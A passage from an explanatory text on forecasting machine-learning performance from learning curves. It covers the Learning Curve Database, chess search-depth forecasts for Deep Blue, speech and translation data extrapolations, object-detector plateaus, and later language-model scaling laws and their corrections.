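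The baseline had the worst fit but made the best forecasts from 80% of the data, significantly better than those of every formula. Going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more examples, so the error barely changes, and a fitted formula can easily be off by more than the small improvement it is meant to predict. Accurate forecasts over this range therefore don't require a formula.

A forecast from 5% covers a twentyfold increase. At that distance the better formulas are hard to tell apart, and the baseline is not far behind them. Between these extremes, the formulas with four parameters did best. The shifted power law is Newell and Rosenbloom's formula for human practice, c + a·(n + n₀)^(−b). MMF, one of the formulas that Gu and colleagues had tried, looks different but is closely related. With s for the error at the start, c for the floor, and k and d as adjustable numbers, it is

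error = c + (s − c)·k/(k + n^d).

Once n^d is much larger than k, this is a power law with a floor and exponent d, so the two formulas differ mainly for small samples. Mohr and colleagues judge MMF best overall based on pairwise tests, although the shifted power law has a slightly better average rank.

These results support the power law for the later part of a curve and count against the plain exponential, which fell further behind as more of the curve became available. They are less useful for judging how far to trust a forecast, because a formula can rank first of the 16 and still be badly wrong. Mohr and colleagues also advise caution about the exact order, because they had trouble getting the fitting software to converge and discarded the fits that failed.

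Their first analysis also concluded that most curves are largely well-behaved, meaning that the error keeps falling and each additional example helps less than the one before. Yan, Mohr and Viering revised this conclusion in *LCDB 1.1* (2025). They found that the original database had usable curves for at most 196 data sets, not 246, and that its sample sizes were too far apart to reveal short-lived rises in error. The new version covers 265 data sets and 32 methods, with four times as many sample sizes, and took about 800,000 hours of processor time.

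About 15% of the curves in the new database departed significantly from good behaviour, compared with 8% in the old one under the same test. On just under 10% of the new curves, error rose significantly at some point as data was added. On some of these it peaked and then fell, as theory predicts when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. On others it ended higher than it had been earlier. The test allows for up to 5% false alarms in the worst case, but it is deliberately strict, and a slightly less strict version raised the share of badly behaved curves from 15% to 19%.

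The risk varied enormously between methods:

| Method | Badly behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| CatBoost (many trees combined) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Standard neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% |

A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a random forest's error will keep falling, but much less confident that a neural network's will. TabNet's high figure came mostly from sudden improvements after a long flat stretch. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small data sets. They knew of no earlier examples of such jumps on real data, so the jumps are some of the first evidence that abrupt transitions like those in the physicists' perceptrons also occur in practice,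 even if the causes differ.

The first database had left out the routine step of rescaling the inputs. Even the most effective kind of rescaling reduced the share of badly behaved curves only from 15% to 12%. It fixed most of the problem for the standard neural network but made little difference to most other methods.

Yan and colleagues also measured how well the shifted power law fitted. Its squared error was typically more than ten times as large on curves that rose somewhere as on curves that never rose. This is unsurprising because the formula cannot rise and fall again. They measured this error on known points, so the effect on forecasts could be larger or smaller.

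Crossing curves also made successive halving, a common way to save computing time, less reliable. This procedure trains all the candidates on a little data, drops the worst, gives the rest more data and repeats. Yan and colleagues tried it on two groups of five methods. It almost always picked the best method or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed, because it had already dropped some of the eventual winners.

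Nearly all the methods in the database ran with default settings, which an engineer would normally adjust for each sample size. Nobody has yet checked on this scale how many of the rises and jumps would remain with those adjustments.

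## Forecasts for chess, speech, translation and vision, 1980 to 2017

Besides predicting how far a classifier's error would fall, researchers between 1980 and 2017 used curves of performance against computing power or data to estimate how much of either a machine would need to reach a set level, usually that of a skilled person. Some of those curves flattened before reaching that level. In other cases performance kept improving, but a new method reached the level first and made the old curve irrelevant.

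### Chess ratings and search depth

Chess gave forecasters an unusually good measuring scale. The Elo system gives every player a rating, and the difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 rating points means an expected score of 76%. Unlike a test score, a rating has no fixed maximum, so a rating curve does not flatten just because it has reached the top of the scale.

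The chess programs of the time mostly won by searching more plies ahead, where a ply is a single move by either player. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested how much each extra ply improved play by having copies of Belle, the first machine to play at US national master level, play each other at different search depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In 1982 an extra ply added 246 rating points on average at depths of 3 to 8 plies, and in a second experiment, published with Joe Condon in 1983, it added 217 points at depths of 4 to 9.

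In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled a rough calculation from those years. By his estimate, each doubling of computing power added about 100 points, and a machine that searched 12 or 13 plies deep could compete for the world title. IBM's Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in most positions when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The estimate was close, but Thompson recalled it long after he knew the outcome, and Deep Blue also searched some lines up to 40 plies deep.

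The measurements behind such forecasts were much less precise than they looked, because each match between two search depths had only 20 games. Suppose the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. The Elo formula then gives it a lead of 191 points. But the standard error of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% range for the lead is about 40 to 480 points. With the same percentage score over 1,000 games, the range would be about 167 to 217. Heinz reanalysed all the published experiments of this kind and found none large enough to establish how much an extra ply added to playing strength, or whether that gain shrank with depth.

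Heinz then ran 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The advantage of an extra ply shrank as both versions searched deeper. The version with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, although it did not lose more often. The straight line was therefore only an approximation, but this result came three years after Deep Blue's victory.

### The forecast for Deep Blue

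The best-documented forecast came from the builders of Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, reported that it examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently played at a level above 2,600. They expected its successor to examine a billion positions a second. With the best shortcuts, searching one ply deeper takes about six times as many positions, so the increase in speed was worth

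log(1,000,000,000/750,000)/log(6) ≈ 4.0 plies.

At 200 points a ply, this would add 800 points and give a rating of about 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. Hsu and colleagues thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger. They expected it to win "perhaps as soon as 1992" with other planned improvements.

Kasparov disagreed. He conceded that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but thought the best players could prepare for its weaknesses. In January 1988 he had said there was "no way" that a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought did so ten months later.

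Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, five years after the earliest date in the forecast. Much of the delay came from building the hardware, which no one could have predicted from the rating curve. Hsu writes in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that work on the new chip got fully under way only in 1992 and that the first usable version came in 1995.

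The 1997 machine was also slower than planned. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the target. At that speed, the 1990 calculation gives 3.1 extra plies and a rating of about 3,220. A player 320 points stronger than Kasparov should have scored about 5.2 points in six games. Deep Blue scored 3.5, even though it also had much better chess knowledge than Deep Thought.

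Six games are too few to measure a rating, but other assessments also put Deep Blue well short of the forecast. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that winning the match did not prove Deep Blue had the higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best program's rating passed the best human's only in 2006, although they cover programs on standard computers rather than IBM's supercomputer.

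One explanation is that the curve measured something slightly different from the milestone. Belle's self-play games measured its strength against a copy with the same weaknesses, while Deep Thought earned its rating against many different opponents. In a match, a world champion can study one machine and adapt from game to game. In 1984 the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 because he knew how to exploit its weaknesses. Kasparov did something similar in 1996, when he was level with Deep Blue after four games and then won the last two.

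Hsu's team responded by giving chess knowledge priority over speed. They put as much of it as possible on the chip and made it adjustable, so they could change the machine's judgement between games. They could have used the programming time to make Deep Blue two to four times faster, an improvement worth 100 to 200 points by Thompson's rule. The 1997 victory is therefore weak evidence that speed alone would have been enough. A fast searching machine did beat the champion within a decade, as the forecasters had predicted, but they were wrong about how soon, and probably about how easily.

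Better software later reduced the computing power needed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a leading program that plays at about 3,400 on modern hardware, would still reach about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer and roughly match Kasparov on a 1994 one. These estimates come from running a modern program with less computing power, not from games against Kasparov, but they suggest that the supercomputer was necessary only because of the programs of the time. Using the old curve to forecast when an ordinary computer could beat the champion would have given too late a date.

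Such replacements are harder to see in a chart of ratings over time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating on the Swedish list rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled only about four years of ordinary progress and coincided with faster test computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3. A curve for one program at different speeds excludes changes of method, whereas a trend over time includes them and can stay straight through many of them if they arrive regularly, much as Asher suspected of wartime aircraft production.

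### How many hours of speech?

Speech researchers score a recognizer by its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. A 1997 comparison by Richard Lippmann found that machines made roughly ten times as many errors as people. Around 2000, researchers commonly said "there's no data like more data", and they were asking for 5,000 hours of recordings where they had once used 50.

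In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, Moore (2003) asked how much training data would be enough. He used results from Lori Lamel and colleagues, who had trained recognizers for broadcast news on up to 140 hours of speech. In one series of experiments, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140. Moore plotted the results against hours of speech on a logarithmic axis, found nearly straight lines and extended them.

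Based on the first set of experiments, Moore estimated that the machines would need 3 to 10 million hours of speech to reach an error rate near zero. A later set gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours. He discusses an error rate near zero as if it were human-level performance, although the two are different. He also estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. With 10,000 hours, the machines would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. An earlier version of Moore's argument, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, used only the first set and gave an estimate of up to 10 million hours.

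The arithmetic for the first set is easy to check. A least-squares line through the series above is

error = 30.5 − 4.34·log₁₀(hours),

in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in data removes 4.34 points, and the line reaches zero at about 10 million hours. For a related series, in which the researchers had filtered out doubtful transcripts, the same calculation gives about 3 million.

The later set is less straight than it looks. With human-made transcripts, the error was 53.1% after 0.2 hours, 33.3% after one hour, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123 hours. A line through all five measurements reaches zero error at 2,700 hours, while a line through the last three reaches it at about 750,000 hours, which agrees with Moore's range. The error fell much faster over the early measurements, so including them lowers the forecast by a factor of nearly 300.

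The choice of a straight line matters just as much. A power law without a floor, error = 31.5·hours^(−0.08), fits the 8-to-140-hour series almost as well as the line does, and both are within 0.3 percentage points of every measurement.

| Hours of speech | Straight line in log(hours) | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| 140 | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 million | 4.4% | 10.4% |
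| 10 million | 0.1% | 8.7% |

If human listeners get 2% of the words wrong, a tenth of the machine's error, the straight line reaches their level at about 3.6 million hours and the power law at around a million billion hours. The estimate of "millions of hours" was therefore optimistic about the old method, and would be even more so if the error rate had a floor.

### Near-human transcription with 2,000 hours

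In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's recognizer, trained on about 2,000 hours of recordings, had matched professional transcribers. On Switchboard, a test of telephone conversations between strangers, the recognizer had an error rate of 5.8% and the transcribers 5.9%. On CallHome, which uses calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

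IBM disputed this a few months later. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, trained a recognizer on 1,975 hours of speech and got error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. The best of their human transcribers got 5.1% and 6.8%. They concluded that machines were close to human level on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome.

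The human figures differ because the two companies measured them differently. Microsoft slipped the test recordings into a week's ordinary work for a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed and a second corrected. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and had learned the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three of them worked independently, a fourth checked their work, and IBM reported the best result. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, call human accuracy a "moving target", because adding more transcribers or letting them confer would reduce errors further. The older 4% figure that researchers had quoted for years came from a "personal communication" with no published data. A forecast of when machines would reach "human level" could therefore have been right or wrong depending on how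 carefully the human transcribers worked.

Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which could have artificially lowered the machines' error rates. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's results. The machine's error averaged 7.5% on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the others, but human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four is a very small sample.

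Comparing Microsoft's 2,000 hours with Moore's millions of hours exaggerates how wrong the extrapolation was, because he was calculating the data needed for almost no errors. A fairer comparison is with the data needed for his lines to reach 5.9%, which is between about 43,000 and 460,000 hours, depending on the experiment. That is still 20 to 230 times as much as Microsoft used. The difference in tasks makes the gap look smaller than it was, because Moore's lines describe broadcast news, where people mostly speak clearly and often read from a script, while Microsoft's system transcribed telephone conversation, which is harder for machines.

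The gap arose mainly because the recognizers had changed. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced the usual statistical model of speech sounds with a deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable units. With just over 300 hours of training data, the word error rate on one set of telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. According to Moore's first two lines, cutting the error by a third from its level at the end of the data would have taken 30 to 40 times as much speech.

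Xiong and colleagues' results show that part of the later progress came from data. One of their networks had a Switchboard error of 7.7% when trained on 300 hours of speech and 6.6% when trained on the full 2,000. The same increase cut its CallHome error much more, from 17.0% to 12.5%. With the 2,000 hours fixed, better language models, which estimate which words tend to follow one another, cut the network's Switchboard error from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining several recognizers brought it down to 5.8%. The language models also learned from hundreds of millions of words of text, which aren't counted in the hours of speech. In Lamel's earlier experiments with 135 hours of automatically transcribed speech, the error was 37.4% when the language model had learned from 1.8 million words and 23.4% when it had learned from over a billion.

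Moore's extrapolation is the clearest example here of a forecast that a new method made irrelevant. Nobody seems to have trained the older recognizers on anything like a million hours, so his lines might have held or flattened. Moore argued that collecting more data was a poor route to human performance and that the field needed "a change in approach" to make the curve steeper. He did not predict that developers would need millions of hours. He was right about the need for new methods, but his numbers gave no basis for predicting when they would arrive.

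Developers eventually used recordings on the scale Moore had calculated. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) traces the growth of training sets from 12,000 hours in 2015 to as many as a million in 2021. OpenAI trained its Whisper recognizer on 680,000 hours of audio and imperfect transcripts from the internet. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), the variety of this data made Whisper robust to background noise, accents and different styles of speaking. Without being tuned to a particular test, Whisper was often competitive with systems that were. Robustness to such varied conditions is a broader goal than a low error rate on broadcast news, so the similarity to Moore's figure is a coincidence.

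### Text and translation

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested whether language researchers were using too little data. Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needs no hand-labelled examples, because any well-edited text shows the right choice. Researchers typically trained on about a million words for this task, and Banko and Brill trained on up to a billion.

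All four of Banko and Brill's learning methods kept improving, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, and none had clearly levelled off at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend less on improving algorithms and more on collecting text. This was good advice for their task, where data was almost free, but less useful for tasks that needed human labels.

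In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google took the idea much further, building language models from up to two trillion words and testing them in Arabic-to-English translation. Translation systems then used such models, which were based on counts of short word sequences, to judge which candidate translation read most naturally. Translation quality, measured by the BLEU score, kept rising as the amount of text grew. Each doubling of the text added roughly half a point with news text, but only about 0.15 with general web text. A forecaster who extended the news trend to the much larger supply of web text would have predicted about three times the actual improvement from each doubling.

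They also found that a very crude way of handling unseen word sequences, which they called "Stupid Backoff", nearly caught up with the best standard technique as the data grew. Methods in general still mattered, however, because neural translation replaced the whole approach within about ten years.

Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared phrase-based translation with the newer neural approach in 2017. A phrase-based system stores likely translations of short phrases and combines them, while a neural system learns the whole task in one network. Koehn and Knowles trained both on increasing amounts of English text with Spanish translations and measured their BLEU scores.

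| English words in training data | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With the least data, the neural system's output was almost useless. Between the first two rows, it improved by about four points per doubling of the data, compared with 1.4 for the phrase-based system. With 24 million words of data, it was ahead. Koehn and Knowles also tested the phrase-based system with a much larger language model, an approach similar to that of Brants and colleagues. This version scored 30.4 with all the data, still slightly below the neural system.

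The phrase-based system was still gaining almost a point per doubling over the last sixteenfold increase, so a forecast of its own score could have been accurate, but it would have been too low for the best available translation. A forecaster could not have seen this from the phrase-based curve alone, and needed to measure the neural system too, with enough data to see it improve.

The crossing point also changed over time. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a neural system with settings suited to small data sets could overtake the phrase-based approach with far less text than earlier comparisons had suggested. Koehn and Knowles's figure of 24 million words applied to one version of neural translation, so a forecaster could not treat it as a fixed requirement of the technology.

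### Object detectors that stopped improving

Computer vision provides a clearer case of saturation. In 2012 Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues asked whether object detectors, which find things such as faces or buses in photographs, needed more training data or better models. The leading detectors of the time compared parts of an image with templates that recorded the typical directions of edges in an object. A detector could use several templates for one type of object, such as one for the front of a bus and another for its side.

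Zhu and colleagues enlarged the training sets and varied the number of templates. When they did not readjust a detector's settings, more data sometimes made it worse. Even with suitable settings and careful handling of unusual examples, performance levelled off at around ten templates with about a hundred examples each. Extrapolating the early gains to a data set ten times larger would have produced a forecast that was too optimistic.

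Zhu and colleagues tested whether the curve had flattened because edge directions carried too little information. They kept the same image features but built templates from shared parts, which the detector could recombine into arrangements it had not seen in training. These detectors did significantly better, so the plateau came largely from how the old detectors used their data, rather than from a limit of the task or the features. In the fuller 2016 version of the study, they conjectured that the biggest gains would continue to come from better representations and learning algorithms that could use large data sets.

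By then there was good evidence for this. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues had used features learned by a neural network to improve the best score on a standard detection test by more than 30%. Someone who took the old detectors' plateau as the limit of machine vision would have been far too pessimistic. Before the plateau appeared, forecasters could also have expected too much from template detectors. A new method replaces an old one only if it is better in some way, so forecasts that ignore replacement usually underestimate the best available performance.

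In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a much larger data set on neural networks. They trained networks on up to 300 million images, which Google had labelled automatically with many errors, then adapted them to tasks such as object detection. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and showed no sign of levelling off at 300 million. Larger networks gained more from the extra images, so testing only a smaller network could have made it seem that more data would help little.

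The logarithmic fit describes these measurements well but is a poor guide to what happens far beyond them. Like Moore's line, it has no limit, so it eventually predicts a score above 100%. It also rests on a short range, from 10 million to 300 million images. Suppose a detector's score starts at 30 with 10 million images and rises by three points with each tenfold increase. A curve that can never exceed 40,

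score = 40 − 10·(images/10 million)^(−0.172),

stays within 0.3 points of that straight line at 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images. At 30 billion the line predicts 40.4, which is already above the curve's ceiling, while the curve gives 37.5. Differences of 0.3 points are hard to detect when each measurement requires an expensive training run. Sun and colleagues had good evidence that 300 million images were not too many for their networks, but not enough to say how much the next hundredfold increase would bring.

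## Neural scaling laws since 2017: tests and corrections

Sun and colleagues had fitted a logarithm to their image results. Later in 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu ran similar experiments and found power laws instead. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of a data set, using about 50 years of processor time. At each share they looked for the network size that did best, so their curves follow the best network they found rather than one fixed network.

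### Three regions and some small exponents

Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than chance. Their image classifiers, which sorted pictures into 1,000 kinds of object, stayed near chance until they had about 25 pictures of each kind. In the second region, error falls as a power law in the amount of data. In the third, the curve flattens at a floor set by mislabelled examples and randomness in the task. Hestness and colleagues reached this floor only on toy problems, so their curves from real tasks gave almost no information about where it lay.

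The exponents were much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that most theories predicted. The last column shows how much more data it takes to halve the error at each exponent, ignoring any floor.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
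| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Image classification (cross-entropy) | 0.35 | 7 times |

These figures apply only if the network grows with the data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. As with the object detectors of 2012, the model caused the plateau rather than the task.

Two very different designs of word-prediction network had exponents within about 1% of each other. A better design lowered the whole learning curve without making it steeper, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that developers could compare designs on small data sets, with less compute. This would work if every design had the same exponent and no error floor, because the curves would then never cross. But they compared only a few designs per field, and the learning curves of classifiers in the Learning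 Curve Database often cross.

The straight lines also depended on tuning. Results for the word-prediction networks drifted above the line at 10% of the full data set, and those for the character-prediction networks at 2%. Hestness and colleagues treated the drift as a sign of badly chosen settings and adjusted the batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates) and the learning rate (how large each update is), which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it biases the test of the law, because the researchers tuned most where the results disagreed with the line. A curve beginning to flatten towards a real floor would show the same drift at first.

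### How large should the model be?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the idea from data to model size and computing power. They used Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When only one resource was scarce, they found

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 for N parameters,

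loss = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 for D tokens of training text,

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050 for computing power C, divided as well as possible between size and data.

Here C is in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%.

None of these formulas includes a minimum loss, although language must have one. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and calculated where their laws had to fail. If developers followed their advice, data would grow so slowly that the third formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the second allows. They estimated that the two formulas meet at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, with a loss of about 1.7, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's Gopher model reached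 about 6,700 petaflop-days the following year.

Developers could use the formulas to decide how to split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. They concluded that big models "may be more important than big data".

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three ways. The third was to fit

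loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the floor, A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. The best division follows from this formula. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a larger N means a smaller D. At the best point, a small shift from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

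The table compares the two rules, starting from the same model.

| Growth in computing power | Parameters, exponent 0.73 | Tokens, exponent 0.27 | Parameters, exponent 0.50 | Tokens, exponent 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

The two rules differ modestly after a tenfold increase in training compute, but after a thousandfold increase the 2020 rule gives a model five times as large as the 2022 rule does, trained on a fifth of the text. Developers had been following the 2020 rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

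Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same computing power as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, including a broad set of exam questions on which it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. This was only one comparison, but they had specified Chinchilla's size in advance, and it was a quarter of the size that was usual at the time.

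### How a wrong slope produced a straight line

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up behind the 2020 rule and got almost the same exponent. Their points lay almost perfectly on a line, so the rule did not come from noisy data. They then made a series of corrections. The table gives their results for one of two data sets, and the results for the other were similar.

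| Set-up | Exponent for model size | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 | 0.997 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for inefficient batch sizes.

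The 2020 study did not count the computation in a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. This left out about 10% of the computation for the larger models of Porian and colleagues, but about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size. Small models with small budgets were still warming up when their training should have ended, so they appeared to need more text than they did. The fixed batch size was also too large for these models, so they got only a few hundred updates.

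All these mistakes affected small models most, and their effect shrank smoothly as models grew. An error of that kind changes the slope of the fitted line without visibly bending it. R² measures only how closely the points follow the line, so it stayed above 0.99 even though the exponent was wrong by a third of a unit. Training more models of the same sizes in the same way would have made the wrong exponent look more certain.

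Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the blame on how the 2020 study counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. From the models in the 2022 study they estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. With N at a million, embeddings make up 83% of the total, but with N at a billion they make up under 5%. When Pearce and Song took the 2022 formula, left out the embeddings and restricted it to the model sizes of 2020, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The true relation over that range isn't a power law at all, but a short stretch of it looks like one.

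They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. That experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since the largest model had only 4.6 million parameters and embeddings dominate at that size. Porian and colleagues attribute about as much of the gap to warm-up and tuning as to counting. Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the allocation in 2022. They explained the 2020 study's different result by its failure to match the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run, but the two teams agree that this accounts for little of the gap.

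### The 2024 re-fit

The correction needed a correction too. The third method in Hoffmann and colleagues implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, but they had trained it on 20, as their other two methods suggested. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to know why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Then they fitted the same formula again:

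Original: loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.339 + 411/D^0.285

Re-fit: loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The re-fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the software stop before it found the best fit. One of the original authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

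The original paper already contained a warning sign, an implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had fewer than 500. The software had barely moved from its starting point each time it repeated the fit, so it kept giving nearly the same wrong answer.

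The effect on loss forecasts is easy to calculate from the two formulas, using the unrounded constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Original constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The formulas agree for a small model but differ by 0.08 at a trillion parameters. That difference is more than half the improvement from the third row to the fourth, which is 0.13 under the original constants and 0.10 under the re-fit.

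The re-fit also gives an estimate of how much following the older advice raised Gopher's loss. Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, which is the floor plus penalties of 0.05 for limited model size and 0.13 for limited data. Chinchilla's is 1.97, with a penalty of about 0.08 for each. Dividing the same compute budget better between size and data removed about 14% of the predicted loss above the floor.

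### Predicting a run before paying for it

Forecasts of loss have been more accurate than the advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3's loss had continued the trend from smaller models for about two more orders of magnitude of computing power, with only small deviations. The trend continued even though GPT-3 was, by the later estimate, far too large for its training data. A curve fitted to one way of training predicts the results of scaling up that same method, even if the method is inefficient.

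The best-known forecast is for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, the team predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. This was a much harder test than the one at Bell Labs in 1993, which extrapolated five times beyond its data, and the team could not have chosen the formula to fit the result because they made the prediction before training ended.

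It was also a single success, reported by a company that chose what to publish. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it, so nobody outside the company could repeat the fit. OpenAI had put much of its effort into making training behave consistently at every scale, because tuning the settings of such a large model by trial and error was not feasible. The forecast's accuracy came partly from this engineering work, so a developer with a less consistent method should expect larger errors.

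Smaller developers have more recent results. *ArchSpace* (2026) froze its fitted laws and compared them with larger runs, and the average error was 0.33% of the loss. This makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is the floor, which a forecaster can get nearly right by repeating the last value. At a loss of 2.00 with a floor of 1.82, an error of 0.33% is almost 4% of the loss above the floor, and a quarter of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. *ArchSpace* also predicted the reduction in loss, which is a more demanding test, and was within 6% for the largest model in each family that it had tuned systematically.

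Developers also use these curves to choose between methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of models of increasing size. The team fits a baseline curve, loss = c + a·C^(−b), and then tries a proposed change at every rung. It converts the resulting loss into the computing power that the baseline would have needed to match it. Suppose the baseline has a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, and the change lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.98. The loss above the floor falls from 0.18 to 0.16, so the change is worth

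(0.18/0.16)^(1/0.178) = 1.94

times the computing power. With the same exponent and a floor of 1.69, it would be worth only 1.45 times. A mistake about the floor therefore distorts the apparent value of research as well as the forecast. The Beam team keeps only changes that help reliably across the ladder, which offers some protection against crossing curves.

### When the text runs out

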